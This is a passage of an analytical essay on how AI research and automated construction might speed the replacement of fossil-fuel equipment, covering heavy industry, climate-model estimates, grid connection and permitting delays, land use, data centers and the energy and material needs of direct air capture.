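Automated construction could plausibly halve the price of a solar farm, since robots would make and install the panels and batteries. But the same robots could mine and transport coal more cheaply. Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, point out that fossil fuel companies already use AI extensively to find and produce fuel at lower cost.

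Fast growth also raises the cost of financing replacements. If investors can earn 30 percent a year by building robot factories, they will want a similar return from a solar farm, and the yearly payment on the farm more than triples. High interest rates would add much less to the cost of Binder's short-lived plastic film. With ordinary long-lived panels, retiring existing power plants early might become less attractive during the fastest growth, just when the economy could most easily build the replacements.

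Coal plants can emit less without closing if they run less often. Solar farms, which are cheaper without batteries, can supply power during sunny hours while coal plants run in the evening. Tong and colleagues found that changing how heavily plants run by 9 percentage points, for example from 46 to 55 percent of capacity, affects their future emissions about as much as changing their lifetime by five years.

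The old plants are also worth little relative to their emissions. Tong and colleagues valued the world's carbon-emitting power and industrial plants at roughly $5 trillion, or about $10 per tonne of committed emissions. Paying the owners that amount would not cover the cost of replacements, but it is far less than the $150 a tonne that carbon removal might cost after years of falling prices. Vehicles, ships and aircraft were worth about $15 trillion and had much lower committed emissions, so their value was around $230 a tonne.

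Cars can still pass the test because electric ones are so much cheaper to run. Suppose someone drives 12,000 kilometers a year and spends $1,600 a year on fuel and upkeep for a gasoline car, but would spend $600 on an electric one. The $1,000 saved each year would pay for a car costing about $9,100 over 15 years at 7 percent interest. Small electric cars already sell for less than $10,000 in China, and automated factories might bring larger ones down to that price.

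Self-driving taxis would also help, because a shared electric car that travels five times as far as a private one avoids five times the emissions each year, and far fewer cars would need replacing. But a driver who switches usually sells the old car instead of scrapping it, often to a buyer in a poorer country, where it may run for another decade.

Buildings are harder to convert in large numbers. A building may last a century, but its boiler wears out in about 20 years, and a heat pump can then replace it. An old house may also need larger radiators, new wiring and some insulation. In the research-only case, AI could survey the house from photographs and design the system, but an electrician and a plumber would still have to install it. Robots will probably be slow to learn this work, because every house is different and people are living in it.

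### Steel, cement and aircraft

IEA's *Energy Technology Perspectives 2020* estimated that cleaning up the power sector alone would bring the world a third of the way to net zero. In heavy industry and long-distance transport, nearly 60 percent of the reductions in its main climate scenario came from technologies then at the prototype or demonstration stage. AI research would be especially valuable here, since buyers cannot switch to clean plants until they are on the market.

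A blast furnace burns coal to reach more than 1,500 °C and to remove the oxygen from iron ore. Hydrogen can remove the oxygen instead, but making a tonne of steel this way takes around 3.5 MWh of electricity, mostly to produce the hydrogen. This replaces about 0.8 tonnes of coal, which costs about $150. Electricity therefore has to cost no more than about $43 per MWh to match the coal, even if robots build the new steelworks for free. Cheap automated construction would help mainly by lowering the price of electricity.

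A blast furnace is easiest to replace after about 25 years, when it needs a new lining. The lining costs nearly as much as a new furnace, so keeping the old plant saves little money at that point. The IEA (2020) calculated that replacing or converting steel, cement and chemical plants when they are due for refurbishment, instead of running them for their full lives, would avoid 57 Gt of emissions. Most of these plants were due for their next refurbishment within 10 to 15 years of 2020. If a clean process becomes available just after a refurbishment, the owner has much less reason to buy it for the next two decades.

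Cement kilns heat limestone until it breaks down into lime and carbon dioxide. This reaction causes about two thirds of the industry's direct emissions, and switching to clean heat would not prevent them. A kiln that captures its carbon dioxide needs extra equipment and energy but makes the same cement, so it will always cost more than an identical kiln without capture. Owners would need a carbon price, a subsidy or a legal requirement to justify capture.

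AI research could change this by finding a binding material that is cheaper than ordinary cement and just as durable. Builders would then have a reason to use it, but they would also want evidence that it can hold up a bridge for fifty years. Carbon capture has been slow to spread. According to *Feasible supply of steel and cement within a carbon budget* (2023), the IEA assumed in a 2010 report that steel and cement plants would capture about 195 million tonnes of CO2 in 2021, but their capacity that year was just under 1 million tonnes.

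Airliners can't simply switch to batteries, because jet fuel holds roughly forty times as much energy per kilogram as today's batteries. Synthetic jet fuel, made from hydrogen and captured carbon dioxide, works in existing aircraft, so it avoids the wait for a new fleet. But making a liter takes about 20 kilowatt-hours of electricity. If ordinary jet fuel costs $0.60 a liter, electricity has to cost less than $30 per MWh for the synthetic fuel to compete, even before counting the cost of the fuel plant. Many ships could use similar fuels after changes to their engines and tanks.

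### How fast past transitions went

Coal rose from 5 to 50 percent of the world's energy supply between about 1840 and 1900, according to the energy historian Vaclav Smil. Natural gas passed 5 percent around 1930 and took about 55 years to reach 25 percent. The older fuels lost share but did not disappear, and the world burns far more coal now than it did in 1900.

Some places have moved much faster. In 2016 Benjamin Sovacool collected examples to argue that transitions need not take generations. France raised nuclear power from 4 percent of its electricity in 1970 to about 40 percent in 1982, and the Canadian province of Ontario cut coal's share of its electricity from 25 percent in 2003 to zero in 2014. Arnulf Grubler, Charlie Wilson and Gregory Nemet replied that many of the quick cases came late, in small markets, or used technology that other countries had spent decades developing, and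 that leaving out this earlier work makes a transition look faster.

Their point matters for a technology that does not exist yet, but it also suggests where AI could save time. If research, testing and the first factories account for much of a slow transition, superhuman research could let the whole world switch at closer to the speed of a late adopter. Sovacool's examples also include strong government programs, which better technology wouldn't supply.

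American railroads scrapped steam locomotives that had many years of life left because diesel locomotives needed so much less fuel, maintenance and labor. The railroads owned nearly 40,000 steam locomotives in 1945 and only a few hundred in 1960. The tracks, stations and customers stayed the same, which made the switch far easier than replacing gas heating across a city.

Past transitions are weak evidence for a fixed limit on how fast equipment can be replaced. None had robots to build the replacements, so past construction rates don't show how fast automated industry could build. Those rates are more informative about the case where AI only does research. The world has never replaced most of its energy equipment in a decade, even for large savings, so anyone who predicts such a fast replacement needs to explain why owners would act so differently.

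### What climate models include

Walsh's *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?* describes how John Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk used the En-ROADS climate simulator to study AI. Without new climate policies, the simulator projects 3.3 °C of warming by 2100, of which electricity use by AI and data centers accounts for only about 0.1 °C. MIT Sloan reports that even a fourfold cut in the energy AI needs for each task makes little difference.

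Economic growth matters more, because people buy more goods and use more energy as output rises. In En-ROADS, warming reaches 3.6 °C if AI eventually raises world output by 25 percent. Users choose the size of this boost. Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence in En-ROADS* explains that the default is zero because economists disagree so widely about how large it would be.

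Sterman also tested what would happen if AI halved the cost of new nuclear plants. Nuclear power grew much faster and replaced many coal and gas plants, but it also took sales from wind and solar, so there was almost no climate benefit.

En-ROADS users who want to model an AI invention must enter the breakthrough themselves, for instance as a new zero-carbon source of electricity. Climate Interactive's *En-ROADS User Guide* lists the assumed delays as 20 years for commercialization, 5 for planning and permits, and 5 for construction. A source discovered this year would therefore first supply power in about 2056, then spread only as coal and gas plants retired or demand grew. *En-ROADS Dynamics* reports that the most favorable preset, in which the source costs no more than coal from the start, lowers warming in 2100 by only 0.16 °C.

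That small effect follows largely from the 30-year delay, an assumption based on how people and companies work today. Superhuman research could shorten the 20 years of commercialization, and automated industry could shorten construction. If the whole delay fell to five years, the new source would have 69 years to replace fossil power before 2100, instead of 44. Even then, only about 3 percent of coal, oil and gas equipment retires each year in En-ROADS without further policies, and the preset breakthrough is not cheap enough to close working plants. The breakthrough also supplies only electricity, so it does little to cut emissions from gasoline cars or gas boilers until their owners switch to electric ones.

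The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) took a narrower approach, leaving out any breakthroughs AI might make. It estimated that wide use of existing AI applications, such as tools that run factories and power grids more efficiently, could cut emissions by 1.4 Gt in 2035, or about 5 percent of energy-related emissions. The IEA saw no sign yet that companies would adopt the tools widely enough to achieve this cut. It estimated that data centers would emit 0.3 to 0.5 Gt that same year. Its 2026 update, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, is mostly about the growth of data centers, which used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025.

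Nicholas Stern and colleagues were more optimistic in *Green and Intelligent* (2025). They estimated that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions from power, food and passenger cars by 3.2 to 5.4 Gt a year by 2035. Their figures assume that wind and solar farms become more productive and that people adopt electric cars and alternatives to meat sooner. Food accounts for 0.9 to 3.0 Gt of the total, so the high estimate depends heavily on what people choose to eat. AI's own emissions would be 0.4 to 1.6 Gt.

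| Estimate | What AI does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| En-ROADS | Uses electricity | about 0.1 °C more warming by 2100 |
| En-ROADS | Raises world output by 25% | 0.3 °C more warming by 2100 |
| En-ROADS | Stands behind a new clean power source as cheap as coal | 0.16 °C less warming by 2100 |
| IEA | Spreads existing applications | 1.4 Gt less in 2035 |
| Stern and colleagues | Improves clean products and speeds their adoption | 3.2 to 5.4 Gt less a year by 2035 |

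AI's emissions come now and any savings come later, which Sterman and Turliuk describe as a "carbon debt". *Rapid AI rollout could add nearly 3 bln tonnes of CO2* (Carbon Pulse, 2026) covers a study that estimates this debt at almost 3 Gt before the savings outweigh it. That is less than a month of the world's emissions, so the direct debt would be minor if AI later sped up the replacement of fossil equipment by even a year.

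The IEA estimated the effect of present tools, and Stern and colleagues added some improvement in products and faster adoption. Only the En-ROADS breakthrough resembles a major discovery, and once made, it is deployed at today's pace. None of these estimates includes robots that build the replacements, or the economic growth that such robots could cause. An economy that doubled every year would pass Sterman's 25 percent increase in about four months.

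## Grids, permits and land for clean power

Most machines that could replace fossil-fuel equipment run on electricity, so they help the climate only if clean power reaches them. Global solar capacity grew by 511 gigawatts (GW) in 2025, or 27 percent, and wind capacity by 159 GW, or 14 percent, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable capacity highlights 2026* (2026).

| Added in 2025 | World | China |
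|---|---|---|
| Solar | 511 GW | about 315 GW |
| Wind | 159 GW | 119 GW |
| Grid batteries | about 250 GWh | more than half |

The battery figure comes from Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), which estimates that the new batteries can move 14 percent of that year's extra solar output from midday to other hours. New nuclear reactors added only a few gigawatts, although each gigawatt of nuclear produces as much electricity in a year as five or six of solar. China is building nearly half of the reactors now under construction.

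World electricity demand in 2025 was 31,779 terawatt-hours (TWh), according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). Solar panels generated 2,778 TWh and wind turbines slightly less, for a total of about 5,500 TWh. To cover all present demand, their output would have to double this many times:

log₂(31,779 ÷ 5,500) ≈ 2.5

An economy that also ran its cars, boilers and furnaces on electricity would need perhaps 90,000 TWh a year. That is about half the energy the world uses now, because electric motors and heat pumps waste much less than engines and boilers that burn fuel. Solar and wind output together grew 18 percent in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*.

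| | Present electricity use | Electrified economy |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of solar and wind output | 2.5 | 4 |
| Years at 18 percent growth | 11 | 17 |
| Years if output doubled annually | 2.5 | 4 |

These figures leave out existing hydroelectric and nuclear plants, which would make the job a little smaller, and storage losses, which would make it larger. Growth of 18 percent a year also gets harder to sustain, because after ten years the world would have to add about 4,400 TWh of solar and wind output every year, roughly as much as the United States now generates from all sources.

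Most of the delay in building a solar plant comes between choosing the site and switching the plant on, not from a shortage of panels. Factories, mostly in China, can already make well over 1,000 GW of panels a year, far more than the world installs.

### From lease to first power

Suppose a developer plans a 200-megawatt solar farm in the American Midwest. It needs about six square kilometers, so the developer has to sign leases with several farmers. Federal rules from 2023 require developers to control 90 percent of a site before they apply for a grid connection and all of it before the detailed engineering study, as Rand, Manderlink and colleagues explain in *Queued Up* (2025).

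The project may also need an environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) makes federal agencies study the effects of projects that need federal land, money or permits. Most solar farms stand on private land and avoid a full federal review. Resources for the Future's *How Long Does It Take?* estimates that projects that went through a detailed review provided about 10 percent of the solar capacity added between 2010 and 2023, and under 4 percent of the wind capacity. A full environmental impact statement, the most demanding kind of review, took an average of 27 months for solar projects and 45 months for wind projects. Many of these projects also waited a long time before the review started or after it ended. Of 16 solar projects with complete records, none was fully operating within five years of its first contact with the agency.

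Meanwhile, the developer joins the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for the grid operator to work out which lines and substations their power would overload. The rules at MISO, which operates the grid in much of the central United States, allow about a year for this. *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation* (2025), by Westphal, a manager at MISO, reports that actual cycles take three to four years. One reason is that developers drop out when they learn what their share of the grid upgrades would cost. Each withdrawal changes the power flows for the remaining projects, so engineers must repeat the study. PJM, the operator for 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., began one recent cycle with 306 projects and had 130 left by the third phase. PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) gives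 average times of 120, 183 and 152 days for the three rounds of impact studies.

After the studies, the developer and the operator sign a connection agreement. Developers who signed one in 2025 had typically waited well over three years, according to Berkeley Lab figures published by the American Public Power Association. More than 40 percent of projects withdraw even after signing.

The typical plant that opened in 2024 took 35 months to start up after signing its interconnection agreement, compared with 11 months for one that opened in 2007. Building a solar farm takes only about a year. The longest delays were in California, and Rand and colleagues attribute much of them to finding a buyer for the power, obtaining permits and waiting for new transmission. In PJM's region, projects totaling about 46 GW held signed agreements, but only about 2.1 GW connected in 2025, according to Energy-Storage.news'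 *PJM awards interconnection agreements to 23 BESS resources*. Faster interconnection studies would therefore have connected little additional capacity in PJM's region that year.

Waits for a grid connection have recently started to fall. Plants that opened in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 4.8 years in the queue, down from 5.5 years for those that opened in 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026).

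### Lines and transformers

Transmission lines usually take longer to complete than solar farms. The grid operator MISO told federal regulators in its *Answer of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, Inc* (2026) that a large regional line typically takes 6 to 10 years. A group of utilities had complained that competitive bidding for the right to build such lines adds 16 to 20 months. MISO called that exaggerated, but agreed that bidding takes some time.

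Lines that cross several jurisdictions can take much longer. The developers of SunZia, an 885-kilometer line designed to bring wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, applied to cross federal land in 2008. The Interior Department approved a route in 2015, New Mexico's regulators rejected the project in 2018, and the department approved a changed route in 2023. Construction began that September, after fifteen years of applications and reviews. It was scheduled to take under three years, which is the most time robots could have saved by building the line faster.

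The equipment is also hard to get. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average US wait for a large power transformer at about two and a half years. The IEA reported waits of up to four years for the largest transformers, two to three years for high-voltage cables and more than five years for some direct-current cables. High-voltage circuit breakers take roughly three years to arrive. Large gas turbines ordered now often won't arrive before about 2030.

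Making a transformer takes only months, including winding the copper coils, drying the insulation and testing it. Most of the wait is for a place in the factory's schedule. Manufacturers have been slow to expand because earlier booms ended and left them with idle plants. In the automated-industry case, new factories could clear the backlog within a few years if steelmakers also produced more of the special steel used in transformer cores.

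AI that only does research could still help the existing grid carry more power. Software can raise a line's permitted load on cold or windy days, when the wires cool faster. Replacing old wires with modern ones that sag less when hot can roughly double a line's capacity on the same towers. Crews often finish this in two or three years because the work needs little or no new land. AI could identify the best lines to rewire within days, which might help more than designing a better new line that takes a decade to get a permit.

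### China and Germany

New Energy World reports that China added 440 GW of renewable capacity in 2025, while all of Europe added 77 GW. China also builds long transmission lines much faster. The Ningxia–Hunan line, about 1,600 kilometers long with a capacity of 8 GW, opened in August 2025, around two years after construction began.

Germany put SuedLink, a 700-kilometer line with half that capacity, into law in 2013 and planned to finish it by 2022. After protests, especially in Bavaria, parliament decided in 2015 that most of the line should run underground, which required a new route. The line is now expected to be finished at the end of 2028. The two years for the Chinese line leave out its planning, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but most of the difference comes from who can object. In China the state plans the line, owns the company that builds it and can take the land,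 and residents have little chance of stopping it in court.

Germany has sped up approvals for wind power while keeping court review. A 2022 law declared renewable power of overriding public interest, which gives it more weight when officials balance it against other concerns such as scenery. Another law requires the states to set aside 2 percent of the country's land for wind by 2032. These changes helped raise approvals of onshore wind farms from about 4 GW in 2022 to about 14 GW in 2024, though developers still have to build those farms.

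### Land and neighbors

A typical American solar farm produces about 0.1 TWh a year per square kilometer, counting the gaps between the rows of panels. If solar farms supplied the whole electrified economy, they would need:

90,000 TWh ÷ 0.1 TWh per km² = 900,000 km²

That is about the size of Nigeria, or 0.6 percent of the world's land. If wind supplied half the electricity, wind farms would spread over nearly 4 million square kilometers. Turbines and access roads would take up only a few percent of that, and farmers could use the rest.

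Suitable land is plentiful, even in countries that farm intensively. The United States grows corn for ethanol on roughly 120,000 square kilometers. Solar farms on that land would produce about 12,000 TWh a year, more than two and a half times the electricity the country generated in 2025. The Climate Leadership Council's *The Optimist's Case on AI and Climate* puts that year's generation at 4,522 TWh.

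Explosive growth would change this quickly. After five more doublings, solar farms of the same kind would cover 29 million square kilometers, a fifth of all land. Binder's plastic film would need a little over a quarter of that area.

Developers face local opposition long before land runs short. In 2025 the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law at Columbia University counted 459 American counties and towns with severe restrictions on renewable energy, 16 percent more than a year earlier. Some ban large solar farms, and others require turbines to stand so far from houses that no site qualifies. The center also found 498 contested projects. Its counts include projects that developers later built, so they measure conflict better than lost capacity.

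In a Berkeley Lab survey published in 2024, wind and solar developers said they had canceled about a third of the projects for which they had sought local permission over the previous five years. About half of the projects were delayed by six months or more. The developers named local ordinances, grid connections and community opposition as the leading causes of cancellation. They may be blaming others for projects that would have been unprofitable anyway, but connection problems and local rules also appear in records written by others.

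Lawsuits add less delay than their number suggests. Opponents sued over a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects that completed a full federal review, according to Resources' *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects*. The lawsuits helped end three projects and significantly delayed six more. But excluding canceled projects, those with lawsuits took about as long after review as those without. This comparison doesn't count any developers who avoided federal land because they feared a lawsuit.

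Governments can also withdraw permission. In December 2024, the Interior Department approved Lava Ridge, an Idaho wind farm with more than 200 turbines. It canceled the approval in August 2025, under a new president.

A rich automated economy could offer neighbors much more. Robots could make underground cables affordable, for example, and developers could pay every household within sight of a wind farm. That would probably settle many disputes, but it would not settle all of them. Some opponents of the Lava Ridge wind project wanted to protect the surroundings of Minidoka, a camp where the United States imprisoned Japanese Americans during the Second World War.

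### What AI tools have shortened so far

The best results come from connection studies. MISO uses a program called SUGAR to model the grid, find overloaded parts and suggest upgrades. In a test on an earlier study, SUGAR identified more than 99 percent of the constraints that MISO's existing software had found and cut the work from months to days. But Westphal expected MISO to need several years to shorten the whole process to one year.

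MISO's rules allow about 100, 105 and 60 days for the three study phases, then 108 days for negotiating and signing the agreement. Even if AI finished every study overnight, the 108 days would remain. AI would help more with the backlog, because engineers could repeat a study the morning after a developer dropped out instead of holding up every later project. That could save two or three years per project where studies are the bottleneck.

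Results are less clear at PJM. It uses HyperQ, a Google tool that checks applications, but was still evaluating the tool's effect as of August 2026, according to its *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026).

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has built PermitAI, a set of tools for environmental reviews. The laboratory's *PermitAI* reports that one tool saved an average of 94 percent of the time staff spend sorting public comments, and that another made research in old reviews about 50 percent more efficient. The estimated savings in drafting were much smaller. The laboratory and OpenAI tested AI agents on 102 drafting tasks from real impact statements, and 19 experts judged that the agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15 percent of drafting time. The agents still needed human oversight, according to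 the laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026).

The 15 percent figure is a poor guide to what AI can do now, because models have improved a great deal since the laboratory ran the test. Superhuman AI could presumably write a whole impact statement in a day. But some of the information still has to be collected at the site, and a survey of nesting birds has to wait for spring. Officials also have to decide how much of the AI's work to check before they sign.

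The table sorts the main delays by what each kind of AI could do about them. The entries are rough judgments, since nobody has tested most of them.

| Cause of delay | AI only does research | Robots also build |
|---|---|---|
| Connection studies | Years become weeks | No further gain |
| Route planning, design and drafting | Months become days | No further gain |
| Wildlife and soil surveys | Some gain from better sensors | Faster, but seasons remain |
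| Transformers, cables and breakers | Small gain | Years become months |
| Construction | Small gain | Large gain |
| Comment periods and lawsuits | Faster paperwork, same legal deadlines | Same |
| Unwilling landowners and local bans | Better choice of sites | More money for compensation |

### Changing the rules

Texas lets new plants connect before wider grid upgrades are ready and cuts their output when the lines are full. This already saves about as much time as AI might save on connection studies. Projects in Texas connect about two years faster than in the rest of the country, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. A bill called the Grid Connection and Congestion Management Act would give other regional operators 180 days to propose a similar service. However, owners lose income when the operator cuts their output, so some projects would need a higher price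 for the power they do sell.

Congress also tried to shorten environmental reviews with a 2023 law that set page limits and deadlines of two years for a full impact statement and one year for a shorter assessment. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) finds that the page limits reduced the length of energy reviews only modestly. Tiered reviews, which build on an earlier study of a whole region, were faster, but agencies rarely use them for clean energy. AI could make regional studies much cheaper, which would benefit every later project in the area.

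In 2025 the US Interior Department adopted emergency procedures that cut the time for an environmental impact statement to about 28 days for some energy projects, including geothermal plants but not solar or wind. A government can therefore shorten reviews drastically without better AI, and can choose which technologies benefit.

Shorter deadlines for filing lawsuits would probably change little. Proposals have included limits of 60 and 120 days after an agency's decision. Of 27 federal cases against wind and solar projects, opponents filed 23 within 120 days.

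The broadest proposal of late 2026 is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which covers permits, transmission and grid connections. An essay in Heatmap argues that all three matter less than whether investors expect an adequate return. In 2023 the developers of 86 New York projects that already had buyers asked the state for more money because their costs had risen. After the state refused, most canceled their contracts because the price no longer covered the cost, and later won new ones at higher prices. Only eight of the 86 are generating power today. The essay recommends letting regulated utilities build power plants and recover their costs from customers. That would make financing cheaper, but customers would pay for more of the utilities' mistakes.

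### Data centers as customers and competitors

AI companies are already changing the grid through the electricity they buy. In Breakthrough Journal's *Could AI Save the Planet?* (September 2026), Ted Nordhaus, a co-founder of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group, argues that their demand could help clean up the grid. He points out that the United States built most of its nuclear plants when demand was growing fast, and rapid growth in China and India drove the spread of solar, wind and batteries. A new solar farm has to take customers from an existing plant when demand is flat, but it can sell to new customers when demand grows. A data center owner in a hurry may also pay extra to get power sooner.

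Demand has also pushed grid operators to process new plants faster. MISO created a fast track for urgently needed plants in July 2025. By the following May, 25 projects totaling about 11 GW had signed agreements, a step that took well under a year instead of the usual three or four.

But much of the new supply comes from gas. US generation in 2025 was 14 percent higher than the government had forecast in 2022, and gas plants provided most of the difference. In the first half of 2026, gas capacity in the connection queues rose from 247 to 305 GW, while solar fell by almost 5 percent to 682 GW. A similar fast track at SPP, the grid operator for the central plains, has mostly benefited plants that burn fuel, according to Grid Strategies' *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report*.

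Data centers also need transformers and circuit breakers, and their owners can outbid a small solar developer. This will slow clean power less if manufacturers expect the orders to continue, because they will then build more factories and everyone will eventually wait less. Nordhaus's argument is therefore more convincing for the 2030s than for the next few years. Even then, it depends on clean plants being easier to build than gas plants, because when demand grows fast, the plants that can connect first benefit most.

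Data centers also face local opposition. According to Nordhaus, more than 70 percent of Americans oppose building them, so the customers best able to pay for new power lines may struggle to get permission to build their data centers.

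## Direct air capture and underground storage

Even if the world ran entirely on clean power, most of today's extra carbon dioxide would still be in the air. Direct air capture removes the gas with factory-built machines, so it could in principle expand much faster than forests can grow. But the machines need a lot of clean energy, and their operators need somewhere to store the gas.

Direct air capture is difficult in large part because carbon dioxide is so dilute in air. At 425 ppm, a cubic meter of air contains less than a gram of it. A machine that catches two thirds of that has to process about 2 million cubic meters of air for every tonne it captures.

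### Two ways to catch carbon dioxide

Stratos, a plant that Occidental Petroleum is completing in West Texas, uses a liquid solvent:

1. Fans pull air past sheets wet with potassium hydroxide solution, which reacts with the carbon dioxide to form potassium carbonate.
2. A pellet reactor mixes this liquid with calcium hydroxide. The carbon ends up in small pellets of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of limestone, and the potassium hydroxide returns to the fans.
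3. A furnace called a calciner heats the pellets to about 900 °C, which splits them into lime and almost pure carbon dioxide.
4. Water turns the lime back into calcium hydroxide for the next batch.
5. Compressors squeeze the gas to more than 100 times atmospheric pressure, so that it takes up little space in a pipe or a well.

Mammoth, which the Swiss company Climeworks runs beside a geothermal power station in Iceland, uses a solid sorbent. *Climeworks Mammoth Facility Output Audit Report* (Hardwick, Nesbitt and Hansen, 2025) describes its cycle. Fans draw air through containers of sorbent until the sorbent is full of carbon dioxide. A door then slides across that part of the container, pumps create a vacuum, and heat at around 100 °C drives off the gas. Mammoth compresses the gas and dissolves it in water before sending it underground. The same sorbent can capture and release carbon dioxide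 several thousand times.

The solvent process runs continuously and suits very large plants, but few heat sources other than burning gas easily reach 900 °C. A solid sorbent can use waste heat or a heat pump. Its containers are also identical, so factories can mass-produce them, which would suit automated industry well.

### The least energy capture can take

Carbon dioxide mixes into air by itself, and separating it again takes work. Thermodynamics sets the minimum, which depends on the temperature and on how dilute the gas is:

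minimum work = *R* × *T* × ln(1 ÷ share of carbon dioxide in the air)

Here *R* is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature, about 298 kelvin. With a share of 0.000425:

8.314 × 298 × ln(2,353) ≈ 19,000 joules per mole

A mole of carbon dioxide weighs 44 grams, so the minimum energy needed to separate it from air is about 0.44 gigajoules (GJ) a tonne, or 0.12 MWh. This minimum depends on the logarithm of the concentration, so it rises slowly as the gas becomes more dilute. Carbon dioxide is about 300 times more concentrated in a coal plant's exhaust than in air, but the minimum energy to separate it there is still more than a quarter as much.

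Real designs need far more energy than the theoretical minimum. In 2018 David Keith and colleagues estimated that the solvent process would use 8.8 GJ of natural gas, or 2.4 MWh, per tonne of carbon dioxide captured. Solid-sorbent designs need roughly 2 MWh per tonne, most of it as heat. They need this much because a material must bind carbon dioxide strongly to capture it from air, where it is very dilute, and the plant must then break that bond to release it. Splitting calcium carbonate takes 178 kJ per mole, about nine times the theoretical minimum for the whole separation.

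A perfect material would bring the separation down to 0.12 MWh, but the plant would still need fans and compressors. If the filters resist the air with a pressure of 100 pascals and the fans are 60 percent efficient, moving the air takes:

100 pascals × 2,000,000 cubic meters ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.33 GJ, or 0.09 MWh a tonne

Compression takes roughly another 0.1 MWh, for a total of about 0.3 MWh.

| | MWh per tonne | TWh a year for 10 Gt |
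|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 0.12 | 1,200 |
| Perfect material, with fans and compressors | 0.3 | 3,000 |
| Typical design | 2 | 20,000 |
| Mammoth, March to August 2025 | 40 | 400,000 |

The last row comes from the audit. Over those six months, Mammoth used 4,822 MWh of electricity and 12,713 MWh of heat to capture 442 tonnes. At that rate, capturing 10 Gt a year would take more than twice the world's current total energy use. That rate is a poor guide to the technology's potential, because the plant was running at about 2.5 percent of its design capacity and equipment such as pumps uses power even when little gas comes through. But the result means that the 2 MWh figure is still based on designs and pilot plants.

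Better sorbents, including those AI is helping to find, could therefore cut energy use by up to about 85 percent from the typical design. Costs would fall by a smaller share. At $40 per MWh, cutting energy use from 2 MWh to 0.3 MWh per tonne would save about $70 a tonne, while the price of captured carbon dioxide is still near $1,000 a tonne.

Construction is a larger part of the cost. In 2023 Occidental expected Stratos to cost about $1.3 billion. Spread over 25 years at 7 percent interest, that is about $110 million a year, or $220 a tonne if the plant captures its full 500,000 tonnes a year. If it captures only half that, construction costs $440 a tonne. For the next few years, AI might lower costs more by making plants simpler and more reliable than by finding a material that binds carbon dioxide slightly better.

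### Ten gigatonnes a year

An industry that removes 10 Gt of CO2 a year at 2 MWh a tonne would need 20,000 TWh of electricity annually. That is 63 percent of the electricity the world used in 2025 and nearly four times what the world's solar panels and wind turbines generated. Supplying it from ordinary solar farms would take about 200,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Belarus.

While coal plants are still running, clean electricity does more good replacing coal power than running direct air capture. A coal plant emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide per MWh, so 2 MWh of clean power can either capture one tonne or prevent about two by replacing coal power. Running the capture machines on coal power would add more carbon dioxide to the air than they removed. Early capture plants are still worth building for what engineers learn from them, but large-scale capture makes sense mainly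 after the power supply is clean.

Capturing 10 Gt a year would take 20,000 plants the size of Stratos, if each captures 500,000 tonnes a year. Together they would have to process about 20 million cubic kilometers of air a year. With air moving through the filters at 1.5 meters a second, a wall of filters 10 meters high would be about 42,000 kilometers long, slightly more than the distance around the Earth. A better sorbent would hardly shorten the wall, because the air would still have to pass through it. Blowing the air faster would shorten it, but would take much more energy.

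The other inputs vary in difficulty:

- **Steel.** If a plant contains 50,000 tonnes of steel, which is only an illustrative figure, 20,000 plants need 1 Gt. The world makes that much in about seven months.
- **Sorbent.** Mammoth used up 6.1 tonnes during the audit, or 14 kilograms per tonne captured. At 10 Gt a year, that would be about 140 million tonnes of sorbent, roughly a third of the world's yearly plastic production. Climeworks has made a sorbent that lasts ten times as long in the laboratory, according to ESG Today's *Climeworks Doubles CO2 Capture Performance at Iceland Carbon Removal Plant*, and that would reduce the amount to 14 million tonnes.
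- **Water.** Keith and colleagues estimated that the solvent process loses nearly 5 tonnes of water to evaporation per tonne captured. For 10 Gt, that is a little over 1 percent of the fresh water people now withdraw, but it would be a serious problem in a desert.
- **Land.** At half a square kilometer each, the plants would cover 10,000 square kilometers, far less than the solar farms that power them.

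None of these would make 10 Gt impossible, but in the research-only case people would have to build all of it. Green Car Congress (2023) reported that Stratos would employ more than 1,000 people during construction and up to 75 once it was running. If companies opened 2,000 such plants a year and each took three and a half years to build, about 7 million people would be working on construction at any time. After ten years, running the plants would take another 1.5 million people.

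### The industry in late 2026

The world's direct air capture plants removed about 1,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide for permanent storage in 2025, roughly what a hundred Americans emit in a year. Smith, Grassi and colleagues (2026) reached this figure in *Current levels of CDR* by counting only removal they could verify. They also lowered an earlier estimate for 2023 because it had assumed that Orca, Climeworks' older plant, was running at full capacity.

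Mammoth has the largest design capacity of any working plant, at 36,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. Latitude Media reports that problems with its collector containers have forced Climeworks to install them more slowly than planned. The company was in such a hurry to grow that it designed the first version of Mammoth before it could learn from Orca. Overlapping projects can save years, but the second plant may repeat the first one's mistakes.

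Climeworks reports that upgrades have more than doubled throughput at Mammoth and halved its operating cost per tonne, and that the first upgraded containers now capture as much as they should. It plans to start testing its next generation of machines there in early 2027. These are company figures. The latest public audit, *Climeworks Mammoth Facility Output Audit Report* (Hardwick and Chatterton, 2026), covers September and October 2025. Climeworks injected 129 tonnes in those two months, a slightly slower pace than over the previous six months.

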